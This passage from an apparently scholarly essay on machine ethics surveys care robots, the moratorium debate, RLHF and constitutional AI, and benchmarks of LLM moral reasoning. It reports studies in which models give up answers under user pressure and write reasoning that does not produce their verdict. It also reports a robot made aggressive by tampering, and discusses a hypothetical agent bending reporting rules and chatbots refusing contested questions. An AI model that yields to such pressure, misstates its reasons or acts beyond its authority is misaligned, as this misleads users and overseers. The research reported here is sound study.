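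Fossa gives an example of the third kind. A weak but clear-headed patient decides to stop eating, and her robot keeps feeding her without hurting her physically. The robot is safe, but feeding her seems wrong.

These cases show that designers must consider more than safety, but not that the machine itself must, because a designer could program the feeding robot to stop when a competent patient refuses. Alejandro Rosas makes this point in Poulsen and colleagues, although he defends moral machines in the long run. He says a present-day care robot can follow rules of the form "if the facts are these, do this". Its programmers use ethical principles to write the rules, and the robot only has to establish the facts. He expects robots to need moral reasoning once they can learn about any subject and move about freely.

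The dispute is then about whether designers can foresee enough. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would make this easier by restricting where a machine operates. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but it can do no harm on a Go board. Robbins later extended the idea to driverless cars, which would run only on roads closed to pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that this would leave all other roads to human drivers, who are more dangerous. Even on a closed road, one car could break down in front of another. Restriction works well for a machine with one narrow job, but people lose more by it when the machine could bring greater benefits elsewhere.

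### How anyone could tell that a machine reasons better

In 1994 the computer scientist James Gips wrote that few people live as "moral saints" but that a robot could. The Andersons think that evolution has disposed people to favour themselves and their own group, and that machines without this bias could serve as role models. The reply by van Wynsberghe and Robbins runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine can reason better than people only if there is a standard of moral truth by which to judge both.
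2. Philosophers disagree about whether such a standard exists and how anyone could know it.
3. If a machine discovered moral truths that people don't know, people would have to accept them on faith.
4. So we have no good grounds for saying that the machine reasons better.

Formosa and Ryan answer with the example of a driver who must either hit a tree and die or hit a child. The driver reacts by instinct, whereas an autonomous car has time to weigh the moral considerations. They think this makes the car's decision better, whatever the nature of moral truth. But weighing helps only if the weights are reasonable, and a car that calculates carefully from a bad rule may do worse than a driver acting on instinct.

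Rosas's stronger answer is that hardly anyone would dismiss human rights as a fiction while philosophers argue about moral truth. There is enough agreement to judge a machine in many cases. If a tired nurse forgets a patient who will soon come to serious harm, and a robot remembers him, the robot has done better. The Andersons would limit machines to cases like this one, where ethicists agree. In such cases, though, the machine is more reliable than the nurse without being a better moral reasoner.

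The critics' argument is stronger when a machine answers a question on which people disagree. Even then, people can check a learned principle by reading its clauses and testing them on further cases, which they can't do with a network that gives only a verdict.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the ability to make them. Poulsen compares this to Socrates' complaint that writing would weaken memory. The comparison is hasty, since a nurse who learns of patients' refusals only by e-mail gets less practice noticing that a patient is frightened or confused. Formosa and Ryan treat the danger as a reason to be careful about which tasks to hand over to machines.

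### Failure, tampering and responsibility

A machine with a good principle can still be dangerous. In 2019 Stephen Cave, Rune Nyrup, Karina Vold and Adrian Weller listed risks of building ethical machines, including that the ethical component might fail, that someone might manipulate it, and that people might give up their own responsibility.

Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield demonstrated the second risk. Their robot helped a person, played by another robot, choose the correct one of two targets by pointing out mistakes. In Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield reports that changing less than one line of code made such a robot competitive or aggressive. The aggressive version sent the other robot to the wrong target. The change was easy because a few lines of code held all the robot's ethical rules. He thinks ethical robots are unusually vulnerable because tampering with those rules could do so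 much damage. But tampering with a simple timer could also be dangerous, since changing two hours to two hundred would stop it from raising the alarm.

The Andersons would hold a machine's designers and builders responsible for its misconduct. Formosa and Ryan compare a robot's owner to a dog's owner, who can be responsible for what the dog does without controlling its every move. They also mention a proposal to make all users of driverless cars pay into a fund for victims. Such a fund would compensate the injured but give nobody a reason to find out which rule was wrong.

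Moral reasoning may also make AI systems harder to control, according to van de Poel. He expects it to produce more unintended consequences and thinks people should set the values that guide how a system develops. His concern is with systems that keep learning, so it applies less to EthEl, whose designers fix the principle before the robot starts work.

### A fixed rule for the medication reminder

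EthEl, the robot that decides when to tell a doctor about a missed tablet, is a good test of both views. A robot designed only for safety would e-mail the doctor one minute after the tablet was due. Formosa and Ryan use EthEl as their example of a machine that must weigh possible harm against the patient's autonomy. The critics can reply that the e-mail leaves the decision to a person, as Corti does. But the timing of the e-mail already affects the patient's privacy and safety.

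The makers could settle that choice themselves with a fixed rule. Suppose that harm would occur T hours after the tablet was due and that the risk rises steadily. After t hours, the harm differential in favour of alerting is 2t/T. The learned principle favours alerting once this exceeds 1, which happens when t is more than T/2. If the patient would lose a considerable benefit (scored 2) over B hours, the benefit differential is 4t/B. It exceeds 3 when t is more than 3B/4. A slight benefit never reaches the threshold. So the robot behaves exactly as if its makers had written:

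*Alert the overseer once half the time to harm has passed, or three quarters of the time to losing a considerable benefit, whichever comes first.*

For this one decision, a fixed rule does as well as the learned principle and is easier to check. A robot using either one would behave the same way. Writing the rule themselves would also usefully require the makers to defend having the robot wait for half the time. In EthEl, that fraction comes from a threshold the program set.

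The later version for the robot Nao is harder to replace. A table could still list the robot's choice for each of the 1,024 combinations of its ten perceptions, so the learned principle is also a fixed rule once the robot is at work. But someone would have to fill in the table, and an eleventh perception would double its length. With a learned principle, ethicists judge a small number of cases, the clauses cover the rest, and the program can relearn the clauses if a verdict changes.

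But the clauses also apply to situations nobody has examined, and they handle some of these badly. Filling in a table would at least force someone to look at each row. Learning is therefore most useful when there are too many situations to review by hand, which is also when mistakes are hardest to find. The critics have the better case for the simple reminder, but Formosa and Ryan have the better case for a robot with many duties, provided that people check a good sample of its choices.

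### The dispute since chatbots began to give moral advice

In 2019 Winfield called the moratorium premature because only a handful of laboratory prototypes reasoned explicitly about ethics. That is no longer a good objection. Snoswell and colleagues write that people increasingly use language models as moral advisers and as agents that make ethical decisions. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) adds that people tend to credit these models with moral expertise.

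The moratorium covers robots whose makers claim the robots can reason ethically, so it would miss most general-purpose assistants. A company can sell an assistant without making that claim, and people will still ask it whether to forgive a friend. Restricting the settings in which it is used doesn't help much either, because people buy such an assistant for its wide range of uses.

Academics have not agreed on whether to build moral machines. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten papers published from 2017 to 2024 and found one openly in favour, two clearly against and seven neutral. A single reviewer chose the papers, partly by following citations, so these numbers are a poor guide to opinion in the field.

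Robbins (2025), in *What machines shouldn't do*, has since made the objection more precise. He argues that people should not delegate any evaluations to machines, because nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates and current AI can't supply the considerations that would justify its judgement. On this view, a care robot may report that a patient is two hours late with a tablet, but it should not conclude that alerting the doctor is ethically preferable. This distinction seems to allow the fixed rule above and forbid the learned principle, although both send the same e-mail at the same minute. That makes sense if the purpose is to ensure that people make the evaluation and answer for it. But people can also answer for a learned principle if they have read and approved its clauses. The objection is stronger against a chatbot, because nobody approves its moral advice before the user reads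 it.

Other researchers now ask how to judge and challenge such systems. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) proposes ten criteria based on how a system functions, because older criteria assumed designs that people could inspect. Aijaz (2026), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, assumes that moral machines already exist and sets out five grounds for contesting them: ethical, epistemological, explainable, empirical and evaluative. She also gives a provisional timeline of when developers can expect challenges. For chatbots that people already consult, a way to challenge bad advice is more useful than a demand for reasons to build them. A hospital considering a care robot can still demand those reasons before buying it, and ask whether a fixed rule would be enough.

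## Language models that answer every moral question

A hospital can restrict a care robot to reminders about medication. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is much harder to restrict because people use it for so many purposes. On the same day it may advise a nurse about a patient's refusal of treatment, a husband about a lie and a manager about a dismissal. Companies also use the same models to build software agents, which send messages, spend money and change records without a person approving each step. The models learned moral judgements from an enormous amount of training text, not from a list of duties supplied by ethicists, and their developers then adjusted their behaviour with further training.

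One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, r. In the usual version, the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

S( r(A) − r(B) )

where S is the curve 1/(1 + e^−x). The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

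This method can learn from people who disagree. Schuster and Kilov (2025) point out in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* that MedEthEx could not, because it needed one definite verdict for each case. But training on feedback tends to hide the disagreement. Suppose 70% of raters prefer an answer that accepts a patient's refusal, and 30% prefer one that urges her to reconsider. The reward model represents this split as a gap of 0.85 between the two scores, since S(0.85) is 0.70. If training only pushes the chatbot towards the higher score, the chatbot will always accept the refusal. Developers limit how far this training can move a model, which weakens the effect but doesn't reverse it.

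Another method is constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Its developers write a set of principles. The model revises its answers to fit them, then uses them to choose between pairs of answers. These choices replace many of the human ratings. Anthropic has also asked the public for principles. About 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They agreed on most statements but split into two groups over others, such as whether an AI system should put the common good before individual rights.

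Schuster and Kilov object that voters cannot foresee how a trained system will apply the principles they choose. In their example, voters approve two principles for a system that advises judges on sentencing, one about the common good and one about correcting historical injustice. The trained system then recommends long sentences for minor drug offences, because it has learned to give the common good more weight. Ross left open this problem of how to weigh duties.

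### A duty or the style that came with it

A model that learns from examples may learn something other than the duty they illustrate. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested for this using six of Ross's seven duties (all except gratitude) and five social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They chose Ross's duties partly because these can conflict. They also note that developers already train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, goals close to beneficence, fidelity and non-maleficence.

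In one item, a user chooses between two software tools for analysing contracts. The model sees up to 40 examples of this user's choices. In every one, the user picks a tool that avoids harm and adapts to its user over a tool that corrects past errors and always works the same way. The model then has to predict the user's choice when the researchers have swapped the styles, so that the tool that avoids harm always works the same way and the tool that corrects past errors adapts to its user.

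| | One tool | The other tool |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | avoids harm, adapts (the user's choice) | corrects errors, stays the same |
| Test | avoids harm, stays the same | corrects errors, adapts |

If a model has learned the duty, it will predict that the user picks the tool that avoids harm, but if it has learned the style, it will predict that the user picks the tool that adapts.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta followed the value in 30% of about 105,000 predictions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, followed it in 40%, and GPT-4.1 in 24%. These averages cover Schwartz's values as well as Ross's duties. Showing the models 40 examples instead of five made no difference. Instructing them to follow the deeper value raised the average to 33%, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

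The examples fit both explanations equally well, so predicting by style is not a logical mistake. MedEthEx similarly had to guess in the two cases its training left open. But an ethicist who uses GenEth would be very unlikely to enter "adapts to its user" as an ethically relevant feature, so the program could not learn it. A language model, by contrast, is given whole sentences and has to learn which parts matter.

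The benchmark also lacks a human score for the same task. People who were told which value a user held predicted the right choice 91% of the time, but that task is easier, and the models did well at a similar one. The benchmark doesn't show what models learn from training on millions of ratings either, because all the examples were in the prompt. Its results matter most for assistants that infer a person's values from her past choices. Ashkinaze and colleagues imagine a patient who always picks doctors who explain things well, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant that wrongly inferred that she prefers family doctors would steer her away from a specialist who explains things just as well.

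### Whether models agree with experts

The best-known comparison between a chatbot and an ethicist is *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, by Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025). They had 900 people rate advice from GPT-4o and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", Appiah's *New York Times* column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the raters found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but not significantly different in nuance. The study did not measure whether GPT-4o and Appiah agreed.

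The researchers recruited these raters online, so the result shows that GPT-4o's advice impressed the public, not that other ethicists would accept it. If laypeople could reliably recognise the better moral advice, there would be less reason to consult ethicists. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution about such results because the column's questions are difficult. The raters may also have responded to the writing, as *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues about an earlier experiment that compared GPT-4 with undergraduates.

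Models can also seem closer to ordinary moral opinion than they are. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared moral ratings by two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of 60 situations. Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so if people rate three acts 1, 2 and 3 and a model rates them 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though none of the ratings match. Similarly, the two OpenAI models rated good acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse.

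*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses criteria written by experts to judge a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion names one thing that a good answer should include or avoid, and has a weight from −3 to +3. For example, in a dilemma about letting chess players train with an AI tutor, a good answer connects the coaches' worry about independent thinking with the players' results in the next tournament. GPT-5-mini made that connection, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, marked the answers against the criteria.

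The researchers scored the reasoning that 14 models produced before answering. On average, it met 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 47.9% of those about how the considerations bear on each other, which come closest to weighing duties. Qwen3-235B did best on the latter, with 65.1%, compared with 51.5% for GPT-5 and 26.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The high figure for harm is less impressive than it looks, because a model can meet a criterion about what to avoid by leaving the subject out.

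Low scores don't necessarily mean that models reason worse than experts, because experts' answers also fall well short of full marks. Chiu and colleagues had experts write two sets of good answers to 30 of the dilemmas, arguing for opposite conclusions, and the sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55. The similar averages suggest that the test doesn't favour either conclusion, but even a good expert answer misses much of what another expert wanted to see.

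Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the test underrates the models. They had models write the criteria, as the experts had done. On 100 dilemmas, lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the experts' criteria. The same models had scored only about 70% when they wrote ordinary answers. Writing an answer involves selecting and arranging points, so leaving a point out doesn't show that the model couldn't identify it.

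Zhu and Lazar also found many of the experts' criteria too narrow. Some combined several requirements, and others required a particular line of argument, contrary to the benchmark's instructions. Rewriting 44% of the criteria raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3. GPT-5.4 proposed the rewrites and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, though both were among the models tested. The rewritten test barely separates strong models from weak ones, since Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. The revision may have removed unfair requirements and may also have made the test too easy.

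These results are good evidence that models can find the considerations that experts think relevant. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a small model with three billion weights, covered 81.2% of the experts' list. The Andersons' problem is how to decide which duty prevails once the list is complete. MoReBench can't show whether a model decides well, because Chiu and colleagues chose dilemmas with more than one defensible answer and designed the criteria to fit any of them. Testing whether models' verdicts match ethicists' would require repeating the Andersons' Ethical Turing Test with current models, a larger panel and cases not used in the models' training.

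### Whether their verdicts are stable

A model that agrees with ethicists on a case may disagree with them when it is reworded. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 dilemmas from one of the Reddit forums used for Delphi's training data, where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault in each dilemma, then changed either the text or the way they asked for a verdict.

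| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the same question again) | 8.3% |
| A small irrelevant edit | 7.5% |
| An added remark meant to shift the blame | 10.8% |
| The story retold in a neutral first or third person | 24.3% |
| The instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| An explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

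Small edits to the story changed the models' verdicts no more than asking the same question twice did. Retelling the story from another point of view changed them far more, although the events stayed the same. Some of that change may be reasonable, since people describe their own quarrels selectively and a neutral account can deserve more trust. It is harder to defend a verdict that depends on whether the instructions come before the user's message or in it.

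In one story, a man tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three models blamed him.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that wording sways philosophers too, but designers can give each philosopher on a panel a different wording and compare the answers. Most people ask a chatbot once, in their own words, and see only one answer.

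Users can also change a model's verdict by pushing back. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, to choose between two answers to moral and factual questions. They then repeated the questions, adding that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without giving any argument for it. The table shows how often the strongest version of this pressure changed an answer.

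| Questions | Pressure towards the correct answer | Pressure away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot distinguish good pressure from bad on moral questions. That conclusion is weak because the models gave the "correct" moral answer only 50.3% of the time before any pressure, which is no better than chance. If the labels were random, pressure towards the "correct" answers would have the same effect on any model as pressure away from them. GPT-4o scored 48.6% on the moral questions and 84.7% on the factual ones, so the moral questions or their labels may be faulty.

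On average, the models changed more than a third of their moral answers because a user claimed that others disagreed, though the rate ranged from about 10% for Llama 3.1 70B to 68% for GPT-4o-mini. Giving some weight to expert opinion is sensible, and the Andersons' requirement does so too, but the models had only the user's word that others disagreed.

### Training on conflicts between duties

Developers might try to make verdicts steadier by training models on dilemmas. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, did this with Gemma-4 4B, a small model from Google. A larger model extracted 185 dilemmas from four classic novels and translated each into logic, with P for the facts of the situation and D₁ and D₂ for the two duties. A logic solver, which is a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together, then tested three conditions:

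- P ∧ D₁ is possible
- P ∧ D₂ is possible
- P ∧ D₁ ∧ D₂ is impossible

In Ross's roadside case, P is the statement that you can't be at the accident and in the café at the same time. You can help the injured or keep your promise, but not both, so the case passes. In the study, 156 of the 185 dilemmas passed.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that the solver can confirm that two duties conflict but cannot measure which is weightier. The case would still pass if the accident had caused only a grazed knee. They left the weighing to the model, which argued each dilemma from five ethical theories and wrote eight answers for each theory. The model then compared its answers in pairs for the quality of their arguments, and training rewarded the ones it judged better.

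After training, the model was more consistent, but its judgement had not improved. Swapping the order of the two options in ambiguous dilemmas from a separate dataset changed its verdict in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% afterwards. When given each side of a quarrel separately, it sided with the person telling the story about as often as before (45.3%, then 44.0%). It accepted users' framing of a situation slightly more often, and its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The researchers used one small model and trained it once in each of three versions of the experiment, but the same pattern appeared in all three.

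A model can also contradict itself while following a single theory. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) told three small models to reason as utilitarians, deontologists or virtue ethicists. They then translated the models' answers to related questions into logic and found contradictions in up to 78% of the pairs of answers, depending on the theory and the scenario. Some of the questions raised slightly different moral issues, so some differences between answers may not be faults.

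Most of these stability studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and these still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the researchers asked in a different way.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

As Meier warned, the reasons a chatbot gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. Written reasoning does seem to have some influence. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, far more than repeating the same question did. But the reasoning doesn't always determine the answer. Kim and Flanigan examined 500 pieces of reasoning from cases in which models gave up a correct answer under pressure. In 16.0% of the moral cases, the reasoning supported the original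 answer, but the model then gave the other one. In 81.6%, the pressure had already affected the reasoning, so it read like an independent argument for what the user wanted.

MoReBench offers only indirect evidence on whether a model's private reasoning produces its answer. Models whose private reasoning scored well also tended to give better final answers, but the correlation was moderate (0.47) after an adjustment for length and weak (0.21) without it. For commercial models, the researchers often had only a summary of the reasoning. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that after training, their model's answers shared fewer words with its private reasoning, although shared words are a poor sign of whether one produced the other.

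A more direct test would be to change one consideration and see whether the verdict changes accordingly. If a model writes that it would press a patient to accept treatment because her life is at stake, researchers could make the illness trivial and change nothing else. They could also edit the written reasoning and let the model continue from the edited version. In MedEthEx, the clauses determine the result of such a change, but with a language model, researchers would have to repeat the test over many cases and wordings, and would still learn only how the model usually behaves.

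### Applying the consensus requirement

The Andersons wrote their consensus requirement for machines with a particular job, but a general-purpose model doesn't work in any one area.

The requirement can still apply to a particular use of a language model. A hospital that uses a model only to remind patients about medication can ask whether ethicists agree about what the model should do, just as it could with EthEl. But the hospital would have to rely on tests of the model's behaviour, because the model has no clauses to read.

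A chatbot that anyone can ask about anything would have to meet the requirement for each question separately, so the model would have to recognise which questions are contested. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues provide some evidence that models can do this, though not well. Their tests included 587 scenarios with a clear answer and 680 ambiguous ones. Before training, Gemma-4 4B called only five of the clear scenarios irresolvable, and it recognised the ambiguity in 16.0% of the ambiguous ones. If it had handed every scenario it flagged to a person, it would have passed on about 109 ambiguous cases and five clear ones, and decided the other 571 ambiguous cases itself. After being shown four chosen examples, the model wrongly called 32 of the clear cases irresolvable.

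A model's inconsistency may be a more useful signal than its own description of a case. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that changing the text of a case was most likely to flip a model's verdict when its answers had already varied across repeated runs. The estimated chance of a flip was 15% to 25% where the answers hardly varied and 35% to 55% where they varied a lot. A developer could put the same question to a model in ten wordings and call in a person whenever the verdicts differed.

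Using a model's inconsistency to detect contested questions would catch some and miss others. A model whose training favoured one side may always give the same answer to a question on which ethicists disagree. Training for consistency makes this worse. It halved the effect of option order on Gemma-4 4B's answers, while the share of ambiguous cases that the model recognised rose only from 16.0% to 19.1%. Removing the inconsistency without improving the model's judgement also removes a warning sign. Comparing a model's split verdicts with those of a panel of ethicists on the same cases would provide better evidence.

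### What to do with a contested question

A woman might ask a chatbot whether she should agree to have her father's feeding tube removed. If the chatbot detects that ethicists disagree on the question, it could refuse to answer, set out several views or leave the decision to a person.

Refusing follows the requirement most strictly, but it deprives her of arguments she may not have considered. Leaving the decision to a person is easy, since it is already hers, but she asked because she was unsure. Setting out several views therefore seems the best choice. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* distinguishes assistants that make moral judgements for people from assistants that help people make their own. Disagreement between moral theories is a serious obstacle for the first kind, which has to choose a theory, but the second kind can help someone deliberate without being certain of the right answer.

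But an assistant that only applies the user's own principles can end up just reinforcing the user's views, and one that rejects some principles has to decide which. An assistant can also favor one side without giving a verdict. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models a story without asking for a verdict, 21.0% of the replies blamed nobody in particular or gave only advice. The share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Much of the advice was supportive and practical, which is unfair to the other person if the narrator was at fault.

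A balanced reply can also be too vague to use. In MoReBench, the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied 32.3% of the criteria for helping someone through a dilemma, while GPT-5's satisfied 67.6%. Chiu and colleagues found that Claude models often weighed the considerations in a detached way and recommended a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps. For the woman with the dying father, useful steps might include asking the doctors what he can still feel and finding out whether he left instructions.

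Developers' own rules make a distinction much like the Andersons'. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, as published in 2025, a model should generally answer moral questions with relevant context, such as laws and differing cultural views, without taking a side, but it should state clearly that fundamental violations of human rights are wrong. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should give balanced information on genuinely contested questions and generally not volunteer its own opinion on the most divisive ones. Neither document defines a contested question by how many ethicists disagree about it, so in practice what counts as contested depends on the developer's training and the model's judgement.

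An agent working alone may have nobody to present several views to. One of MoReBench's examples is a research agent that could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. Under Anthropic's constitution, raising concerns, asking for authorisation or declining to continue is preferable to drastic action on the model's own initiative. OpenAI's 2025 rules limit an agent to the scope its user has agreed to. Under either approach, the agent should report honestly and ask someone with authority to change the allocation. Ethicists who disagree about the children's case might still accept this as a default, though the children may go without medicine while the agent waits for a reply.

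Schuster and Kilov suggest treating such systems like unelected officials, who often make contested decisions without a vote or any special moral expertise. People can reasonably accept those decisions if elected bodies indirectly oversee the officials, who must also give reasonable justifications that people can challenge. This is more practical for a general-purpose model than waiting for ethicists to agree on every question. But Schuster and Kilov stress that the justification has to be the real basis of the decision. A doctor who thinks that EthEl alerts her too soon can find the clause and ask for a different threshold. If a language model gives her a reason, she can show that it is a bad one, but correcting it may not change what the model does next time.
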